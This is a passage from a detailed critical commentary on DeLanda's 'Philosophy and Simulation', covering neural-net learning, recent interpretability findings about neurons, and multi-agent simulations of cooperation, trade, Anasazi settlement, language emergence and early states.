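where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose a hidden unit with activity 0.6 feeds an output unit through a weight of 0.5, and the output is 0.7 when it should be 1. With the usual S-shaped response, the slope at the output is 0.7 × 0.3, so the error signal is (0.7 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.063. Multiplying this by 0.6 gives a gradient of about −0.038 for the output weight. The gradient for a weight between a fully active input and the hidden unit is the same signal multiplied by the output weight and the hidden unit's slope, which is −0.063 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about −0.008. Because both gradients are negative, both weights rise, the earlier one by a fifth as much.

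This is gradient descent, and DeLanda likens it to the way a physical gradient cancels itself. He says it ensures convergence on the target (p. 88), which is too strong. A net can settle where every small change increases the error, even though the error is still large, just as a population can get stuck on a low peak of a fitness landscape. He also states that back-propagation has no anatomical counterpart in real brains (p. 96). Neuroscientists have since proposed ways brains might approximate it, but the question is unsettled. His argument requires only that the net and the animal share a capacity, but this also makes a net's success weak evidence about how an insect learns.

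### Evolved bodies and learned associations

Inherited behaviour needs no training, because evolution can set the weights. In a simulation that Karl Sims published in 1994, creatures evolved their bodies and neural nets together (pp. 86–87). Each simulated gene specified a body part's size, its joint and the perceptron that moved the joint. The perceptron's inputs were the joint's angle and any contact with other parts or the ground. To evolve swimmers, Sims turned gravity off, made the surroundings viscous and rewarded speed. To evolve walkers, he restored gravity and added a floor with friction.

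Randomly assembled bodies that couldn't move coherently evolved into snakelike swimmers, creatures with paddles or rows of flippers, and walkers with a variety of gaits. When a mutation duplicated a limb, the copy had a working controller. DeLanda concludes that coordinated movement can emerge without central commands from a brain. The modular limbs support this, but Sims's design also allowed neurons that belonged to no body part and could act as a central controller, so the gaits don't prove that local control was enough.

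DeLanda outlines a model of conditioning that uses two multilayer neural nets (pp. 89–90). One has fixed weights, as if evolution had already shaped it, and produces the reflex in response to the taste of sugar. The other learns to represent odours. When an odour and the sugar occur together, the connections between the two nets' hidden layers change, until the odour's hidden pattern can recreate the sugar's pattern and trigger the reflex. The design simplifies published models, and DeLanda reports no simulation of it. It shows how an association could work through a representation, but doesn't establish that this happens in bees.

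### Categories without words

Pigeons can learn to peck when a photograph contains a person. In one experiment they saw more than a thousand slides of people who varied so much in posture, dress and angle that no simple cue such as colour could explain the birds' success (p. 96). DeLanda compares this ability with a face-recognising neural net that the philosopher Paul Churchland describes. The net had 64 × 64 input units for the image, 80 hidden units and eight outputs: one for "face", two for male and female, and five for a code that identified the person. The training set contained photographs of 11 people and of objects other than faces.

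The trained net recognised new photographs of the same people almost flawlessly, and could identify them even with 20 percent of the face hidden (pp. 97–98). It could do this because of its hidden layer, whose 80 activity levels are the coordinates of a point in an 80-dimensional possibility space. Training first divided this space into regions for faces and non-faces, then split the face region by sex and finally by person. Typical examples lay near the middle of a region and ambiguous ones near its borders.

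DeLanda infers from this that a net can capture an objective category without linguistic resources, by turning similarity between things into closeness between patterns (p. 98). He says the words on the output units play no part in this, and he is right that arbitrary numbers would have served equally well. The result shows that categories don't require words, but somebody still specified which photographs belonged together, so it doesn't show that a net can learn categories without a teacher.

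DeLanda then introduces the self-organizing map, which learns without target outputs (pp. 104–106). Its units form a grid, and each has one weight for every input. The program finds the unit whose weights best match an input and moves them closer to it. If the input is (1, 0) and the winning weights are (0.6, 0.2), moving them halfway changes them to (0.8, 0.1). The weights of neighbouring units also move, but less, and the neighbourhood shrinks as training continues. Similar inputs end up in nearby parts of the grid, where other nets can retrieve them. DeLanda acknowledges that the measure of similarity still comes from outside (p. 110). Two things can look different but sound alike, and evolution has equipped animals to ignore the many similarities that don't matter.

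Recent work on much larger image models also finds categories with an internal geometry. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, which features Dan Balsam of Goodfire, a rabbit occupies a few dimensions of a model's activity rather than one, with the ears and face in different places. As a wolf walks, the activity in the wolf subspace moves in step with it.

### Many units, each with one job

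The hidden pattern is a *distributed representation*, a pattern of activity across many units in which no single unit stands for the whole. The net stores weights that can recreate the pattern from the right input, rather than the pattern itself. The same weights can serve many patterns, which is why DeLanda compares this to a hologram (p. 90). If each of 80 units stood for one thing, they could represent only 80 things, but 80 units that are either on or off have 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible patterns.

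Researchers who study the insides of trained nets once thought that individual neurons responded to a hopeless mix of concepts. The best-known case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, *superposition*, was that a net with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

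Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activity separately. This is compatible with distributed representation. For example, if one unit responds to beards, another to glasses and a third to round jaws, each has a single job, but only their combination identifies a particular man.

Language models seem to store facts in this way. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Still, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. One neuron, for instance, contributes the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool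 called John the Ripper. Neurons also have predictable effects. In Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* (2026), selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

The hologram comparison is less accurate, because it implies that every hidden unit takes part. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced all but the strongest neurons in a language model as it processed each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in error in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Representations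 in these models therefore involve many units, but far from all.

Cammarata's view fits another part of the book better than superposition does. DeLanda says that features shared by the training examples have the largest effect on the hidden pattern (p. 89), and a V shape common to cats and cars is such a feature. However, Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Among the critics quoted in *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. The two sides disagree about how legible single neurons are, but neither suggests that each concept has its own neuron.

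### Stories without a body

The most elaborate program in Chapter 7 is Discern, by Risto Miikkulainen, which paraphrases short stories and answers questions about them. It uses *scripts*, outlines of routine situations. A restaurant script has scenes such as ordering and eating, roles such as customer and waiter, and a typical outcome in which the customer is less hungry and has less money. Someone who knows the script can infer that the customer paid even if the story omits it. Researchers in symbolic AI wrote scripts by hand, whereas Discern learns them from regularities in example stories.

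Discern has eight modules (pp. 106–107). One turns a sequence of words into roles, such as who acted and on what, and another fits those roles into a script. Two reverse these steps to produce sentences, and two others handle questions and paraphrases. The last two are memories built from self-organizing maps, one for words and one for stories. The story memory is a pyramid, with scripts at the top, variants such as a fast-food restaurant below them, and the people and things that fill the roles at the bottom.

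The two modules that parse words and roles are recurrent nets. Such a net copies its last hidden pattern and feeds it back in with the next input, so it can learn regularities that unfold over time. DeLanda notes that it can learn to predict the next word of a sentence (pp. 104, 160). Current language models also learn mainly by predicting what comes next in a text, although most use a different architecture and far more text.

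DeLanda argues that because Discern has no body, it cannot tell which parts of an image matter for deciding who did what to whom, or understand how a cause is connected to its effect (p. 108). An animal filters what matters through inherited tendencies, habituation to harmless stimuli, conditioned associations and habits, and it knows where things are in relation to itself. He adds that neural nets are poor at *binding*, such as matching a pronoun to a name (p. 109).

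As claims about performance, these have not held up. Models trained largely on text now answer questions about almost any short story, match pronouns to names and explain what caused what. They even have something like the division of labour DeLanda expects of an animal, whose habits handle routine details and free its attention for what matters. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team found that the model Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing.

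A weaker version of the claim has not been refuted. People with bodies wrote the text, and they had already chosen what was worth mentioning. DeLanda observes that printed sentences help Discern because their grammar marks who acts on whom, which a visual scene does not do (p. 107). So a system can do without a body if it learns from creatures that have them, but nobody has shown that it could acquire the same sense of relevance without their help.

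### What the patterns are about

The harder question is whether such a system's states are about anything, a property philosophers call *intentionality*. Convention links a word to its object, but a distributed representation forms by adapting to an external reality, so DeLanda calls its connection to the world non-arbitrary. He concludes that multilayer nets offer a plausible account of intentionality (pp. 90–91). But a disembodied net doesn't display it, because its outputs affect nothing and the experimenter has selected its inputs. If the net controls a body in a space that can affect it, "one feels compelled" to call the behaviour intentional.

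DeLanda's example is Latent Energy Environments, or LEE, by Filippo Menczer and Richard Belew. Its creatures search for pieces of food that yield energy only in certain combinations, and moving uses energy. They carry the pieces in a simulated gut whose contents they can sense. In one version, a creature's neural net issues movement commands and also predicts where food is. The program compares each prediction with what the creature then finds and back-propagates the error (p. 92). No trainer has to supply the correct answers, although programmers wrote the table of food combinations and decided that the nets should predict food.

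This argument contains two standards for aboutness. Language models seem to meet the first, non-arbitrary adaptation to something external, because they adapt to what people have written, and the next word in the text corrects each prediction. They do not meet the second, which also requires a body with needs. Feeling compelled to attribute aboutness to a system cannot decide between these standards, since people also say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

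Sceptics reply that training on text compares words only with other words. If two different worlds produced the same texts, they would produce the same model, so nothing in the model could determine which world it was about. The sociologist Elena Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, argues that systems like ChatGPT take part in communication without understanding its content, and that users create relevant information for themselves from the output, which would mean that readers determine what the output is about.

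But the texts themselves depend on the world. People write that knives cut bread because knives do, and a model that learns the pattern is connected to knives through the texts. Most people know of neutrinos only from other people's words, yet they can talk about them. The sceptic can answer that these people have seen and handled many other things, which a model trained only on text has not. Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025), as Robin Manley summarises it, argues instead that language models have separated language from cognition, and that sceptics such as Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky share an error with other current approaches to AI.

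DeLanda draws a related distinction between *signification*, the meaning of words and sentences, and *significance*, the difference something can make to an animal's life (p. 94). Language models are evidence that a system can do a great deal with signification alone. They don't show whether anything has significance for them, and significance is the part of intentionality that his argument about bodies depends on.

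His own examples make it hard to say what would settle the matter. LEE's creatures have bodies only in the sense that a program keeps track of their position and the contents of their gut. He also says that a net can simulate hunger by capturing only its effect on motivation, not how it feels, because rats still seek food after surgeons remove their stomachs (p. 100). By that standard, a language model that runs commands on a computer, receives the results and pursues a goal already meets much of his requirement, and someone who denies that it has real needs should say the same of LEE's creatures.

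### Machine intelligence in the book

DeLanda was interested in artificial intelligence before he wrote the book, mainly as a philosophical test case. In a 2008 lecture at the architecture school SCI-Arc, he traced the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural nets to the older one between Kant and Hume. He argued that neural nets provide a technological model of know-how, or thinking without symbols. Chapters 6 and 7 of the book develop that idea through bees, pigeons and chimpanzees.

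At the end of the last chapter, DeLanda looks ahead. He mentions software that learns its users' habits and programs that trade computing resources over the internet, then turns to what social scientists might do with simulations (p. 183). The book does not predict superintelligent machines or warn about AI.

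## Simulated societies: cooperation, trade and language

The last four chapters of *Philosophy and Simulation* turn from single animals to groups. DeLanda uses multi-agent simulations, programs in which many rule-following or learning agents interact, to study how cooperation, trade, language and government could have arisen among primates and early humans. He places cooperation and trade before language, so the simulated agents must be able to cooperate and trade without talking.

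### Cooperation among primates

An animal that grooms another spends time and energy with no guarantee that the other will return the favour. Game theorists model this with the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater scores T and the cooperator scores S. Two cooperators score R each and two cheaters score P each, with T > R > P > S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does, but two cheaters each score less than two cooperators.

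A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone, and DeLanda counts such equilibria among his singularities (pp. 113–114). In a single game the only one is mutual cheating. Repetition makes others possible, provided that nobody knows which round will be the last. *Tit-for-tat*, for example, cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. Let *w* be the chance of another round. Since Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, a rival's best reply must be one of three patterns:

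| Play against Tit-for-tat | Expected total | w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − w) | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Always cheat | 5 + w/(1 − w) | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Cheat and cooperate by turns | 5/(1 − w²) | 6.7 | 9 | 26.3 |

Against Tit-for-tat, constant cheating stops outscoring cooperation at *w* = 1/2. Alternating between cheating and cooperating still scores higher than cooperation until 3(1 + *w*) reaches 5, at *w* = 2/3. At or above that value, no strategy can do better against Tit-for-tat than Tit-for-tat itself does.

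Researchers combined the Prisoner's Dilemma with genetic algorithms to learn whether a population would come to cooperate. In DeLanda's account of the first such simulation, the population began as a mix of constant cheaters, unconditional cooperators and Tit-for-tat. The cheaters ran out of victims, and Tit-for-tat dominated after 50 generations (p. 117).

The original experiment, reported in Axelrod (1987), *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started with 20 random strategies of 70 genes each, which played against eight fixed opponents from an earlier tournament. Over 40 runs of 50 generations each, the evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit-for-tat 95 percent of the time. In 11 of the runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better than Tit-for-tat by cheating on the first move to find out whom it could exploit. Axelrod also ran ten simulations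 in which the evolving strategies played one another. Cooperation declined at first, then recovered after ten or twenty generations as players who reciprocated began to prosper.

DeLanda is right that longer runs can end differently. In a population of Tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do equally well, so their numbers can drift upward until cheaters can exploit them. The strategy *Pavlov* prevents this. It repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S. If a Pavlov player cheats an unconditional cooperator by mistake, it earns 5 and keeps cheating, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread. Two Pavlov players also recover from a mistake. The victim switches to cheating, both earn 1, and both go back to cooperating, whereas two Tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating in turn. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported Pavlov's unexpected success in long evolutionary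 runs in *Nature*.

That success depends on the payoffs and on whether players move simultaneously. Against a constant cheater, Pavlov cooperates every other round, so the cheater's expected total is (5 + *w*)/(1 − *w*²). At *w* = 0.9 this is 31.1, slightly more than the 30 that Pavlov earns against itself, so with the usual payoffs cheaters can invade. If T is 4 instead of 5, the cheater gets only 25.8. Grooming animals take turns, which raises another difficulty. According to *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), theory predicts that Pavlov wins only if the players act simultaneously. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that when players alternate, neither Tit-for-tat nor Pavlov can correct errors against its own kind.

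García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be destabilized by mutants that do no harm themselves but allow others to invade. Populations therefore keep moving between cooperation and cheating. This weakens the comparison with a chemical clock, which returns to its rhythm after a disturbance. DeLanda partly anticipates the point when he writes that a population may spend most of its time on the way to an equilibrium (p. 118).

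The shape of this possibility space also depends in part on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, found that using only the three strategies in DeLanda's story overestimates cooperation, compared with using the full set of strategies that respond to a partner's last move.

Besides reciprocity, DeLanda considers how kinship and clusters of neighbours can protect cooperation. In one simulation, 100 neural nets in 20 groups of relatives could share or hoard food, and generosity survived toward relatives but not toward strangers. He concludes only that stable cooperation among our ancestors is plausible (pp. 121–123).

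### Norms and those who enforce them

Hunting in a group is harder to sustain than grooming, because everyone eats the meat whether or not they hunted. If cooperation triples the value of each hunter's effort and ten people share the result, each hunter gets back only 0.3 units for every unit contributed. Tit-for-tat doesn't help, because a hunter who retaliates by staying home also hurts the hunters who cooperated. The group needs to punish cheaters specifically, but punishing leaves the punisher worse off, and people who leave it to others are also cheating.

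DeLanda describes a simulation in which agents inherit degrees of boldness (willingness to cheat) and vengefulness (willingness to punish). Boldness fell at first because punishment put cheaters at a disadvantage. With few cheaters left, vengefulness became a burden with no benefit and declined, and then boldness returned (p. 125). The proposed remedy is a *metanorm*, a tendency to punish those who fail to punish. Axelrod had suggested this possibility in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*.

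DeLanda makes metanorms the final step in "the transition from animal to human communities" (p. 126), and later uses them to explain how habits of speech became rules. The evidence for metanorms is too weak to support either claim. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and found that running it longer or slightly changing some parameters could reverse its results. DeLanda's endnotes do not mention their paper. His other example is a simulation in which groups could reject applicants, and vengeful members could leave and join another group. Cooperation did best when all these options were available, so the result may be due as much to members and groups choosing each other as to punishment.

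### Trade without an auctioneer

In the middle Palaeolithic, some flint travelled about 100 kilometres from its source, and by the upper Palaeolithic some travelled 400 (p. 129). Trade could explain this, but many anthropologists distrust economic models that assume people calculate perfectly. These models also rely on an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices and lets nobody trade until supply matches demand. At that equilibrium price, no further exchange can benefit one party without harming the other.

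Chapter 9 presents two simulations without the auctioneer. In the first, "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory and no concept of profit. Their only constraint is that they refuse deals that would leave them worse off. The program continuously matches their bids and offers at whatever the current prices are, yet the traders still end up close to equilibrium. DeLanda infers that the structure of the interaction, which resembles haggling in a bazaar, matters more than the cleverness of the agents (p. 135).

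The second simulation, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape, places 200 agents on a grid where they gather sugar and spice and must consume both to survive. Suppose two agents each need sugar and spice equally. One has 5 units of sugar and 20 of spice, so it values a unit of sugar at 20/5 = 4 units of spice. The other has 20 of sugar and 5 of spice, so it values a unit of sugar at 1/4 of a unit of spice. The bargaining rule sets the price at the geometric mean of the two values, √(4 × 1/4) = 1. After seven one-for-one swaps, each agent has 12 units of one good and 13 of the other, and their valuations are nearly equal. Many such meetings brought prices across the population close to a single value. The remaining spread grew when agents could not see as far, died sooner or changed their tastes (p. 137).

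DeLanda treats each agent as a whole community, and claims only to have removed an objection to the idea of Palaeolithic trade. The zero-intelligence traders support that claim, but Sugarscape supports it less because its agents know exactly what each good is worth to them. Neither simulation allows robbery or broken promises, which would have been the main risks when strangers met. Both therefore assume cooperation between communities, although in Chapter 8 cooperation was hard to secure even within a single community.

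### A valley in Arizona

DeLanda's best-tested social model concerns the Anasazi, who farmed maize in the Long House Valley of northeastern Arizona until they left around 1300. The simulation covers AD 800 to 1300. Each agent is a household of five people who each eat 160 kilograms of maize per year and can store a surplus for up to two years. After each harvest, the household estimates whether it will have enough for the coming year. If not, it moves to free farmland near drinking water. A household that runs out of food disappears. Researchers reconstructed the changing harvests from evidence about past climate, groundwater and soil (pp. 143–144).

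The simulated population rose and fell at mostly the right times, and households gathered in large villages or dispersed much as the real ones had. But the simulated population was too large, and the model packed too many households into single settlements. It also failed to reproduce the final departure, because the simulated valley could still feed a smaller, scattered population. DeLanda takes this failure to suggest that food was not the whole reason for leaving, and he proposes social ties and magical beliefs, which the model left out, as other possible reasons.

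The researchers fed the reconstructed harvests into the model, so some of the match may come from the harvests and not from the rules for households. The match is therefore better evidence that maize and water limited the population than that families made decisions in this way. The model's failure is also hard to interpret. Whether anyone could have stayed after 1300 depends on the estimate of what the valley could support, and that estimate may have been too high, since the model's numbers were inflated. Even if the estimate is right, disease, violence or belief could have driven people out.

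The chapter's other archaeological example, a simulation called Magical, failed in a more informative way. Its agents foraged for hazelnuts on a Scottish island and dropped stone tools as they went. No run reproduced the real distribution of tools, which counts against the hypothesis that hazelnuts alone determined where people camped (pp. 140–142).

### From whole utterances to sentences

Chapter 10 begins by discussing names. In one simulation, pairs of agents look at geometric figures. One agent says an invented word for a figure, and the other guesses which figure it means. The speaker can correct a wrong guess by pointing. Each agent keeps score of which words have worked, and eventually all the agents use the same words (pp. 150–151).

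Sentences are harder. DeLanda supposes that early utterances were single pieces, such as "FullMoonCausesLowTide", a useful thing to know for people who gather shellfish (p. 152). To explain how such pieces broke up, he adapts a simulation by the linguist Simon Kirby in which each generation teaches the next (pp. 156–159). Students hear utterances paired with their meanings, which the program writes in the form Causes(Full Moon, Low Tide). The process then has four steps:

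1. A student memorises "FullMoonCausesLowTide" and "FullMoonCausesHighTide" as unrelated wholes.
2. The student notices the shared part and replaces both with a pattern, "FullMoonCausesX".
3. Comparing "FullMoonCausesLowTide" with "NewMoonCausesLowTide" yields a second pattern, in which the cause varies.
4. Combining the two patterns gives Causes(Y, X), with separate words for events and for the relation between them.

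The patterns spread because teaching is incomplete. A typical run has five objects and five actions, and since the two objects in a sentence must differ, there are 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 possible meanings. Each teacher expresses only half of them, so an utterance learned as a whole has a one in two chance of reaching the next generation, and about one in a thousand of lasting ten. A word for one object could occur in 40 of the 100 sentences. If the teacher picks 50 at random, the chance that none contains the word is less than one in a billion billion. Noam Chomsky and others had argued that children hear too little speech to learn a grammar without innate rules. In this simulation, hearing only part of the language helps grammar spread.

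Hui finds this discussion one of the strangest in the book. He objects that it makes logical form "the ultimate pursuit of language" and gives symbolic logic priority over other kinds. The simulation is open to this objection because the programmer built its meanings from a relation and two terms, and the utterances break up along those same divisions.

DeLanda concedes much of this. He calls the agents' direct access to meanings a major limitation (p. 156), and he says the notation and the learning algorithm partly contained the grammatical rules and categories, so these did not emerge (p. 164). He would prefer recurrent neural nets that learn which words occur together, in a community that turns habits into obligations.

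The chapter also offers a better reply. DeLanda holds that animals already perceive scenes in terms of who acts on what (p. 161), so the division into parts might come from perception rather than logic. That would answer Hui if it were true, but no simulation in the chapter derives grammar from perception. Kirby's model shows how speech could come to mirror thoughts that already have parts, but not where those parts came from.

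### Leaders and legitimacy

Language lets people believe that a king descends from the gods, and in Chapter 11 DeLanda uses such beliefs to explain the first states. Some of the chapter's simulations don't include these beliefs. In one, agents propose plans for gathering food, and those whose plans others often adopt become leaders. Lasting leadership appeared most readily where food was both scarce and concentrated. In another, based on chiefdoms in Tonga, weaker taboos on marrying relatives produced greater differences in rank, since high-ranking families no longer had to marry down (pp. 169–173).

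To model how a ruler's authority becomes legitimate, DeLanda proposes *belief-desire-intention* agents. Such an agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, then uses them to derive a list of options. It adopts as goals the options it wants and can achieve, and these goals become intentions when it commits to a course of action. DeLanda suggests letting agents attribute beliefs and desires to one another and then to the sun, rain and soil. An agent could then blame a bad harvest on an angry fertility goddess. If agents also argued with and persuaded one another, a shared religion might emerge that justified the ruler's authority (pp. 167–169).

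He acknowledges that nobody had built this. It also shares the language model's weakness, because a programmer who lets agents treat the soil as a person has already supplied the beginnings of the belief. Agreement on a particular set of gods and on who speaks for them could still emerge.

### Possible causes and actual ones

Each of these models shows one way a pattern could arise, but other mechanisms may produce the same pattern. Reciprocity, kinship and clustering can each sustain cooperation, for example, so knowing that early humans cooperated isn't enough to identify which of them was at work. DeLanda values results that hold across different mechanisms because they suggest a shared structure. But the more mechanisms lead to the same result, the harder it is for a historian to infer from it which one operated.

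Only independent evidence can narrow the choice. Archaeologists believed that slaves built the pyramid of Giza until excavators found cemeteries where even the workers had received respectful burials (p. 176). The Anasazi and hazelnut models can be tested in this way because their output resembles archaeological remains, but the first words left no such trace.

García and Traulsen suggest that new methods from AI could produce richer models of cooperation. One possibility is agents built on language models, which can argue and persuade, as DeLanda's account of religion requires. A programmer need not script each step by which these agents reach a convention, which would ease the worry that somebody wrote the pattern in by hand. But language models make the difficulty worse for questions about origins. They were trained on text by people who already had language, norms and markets, and who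 had written at length about Tit-for-tat, so cooperation or a shared vocabulary among the agents may come partly from that text.
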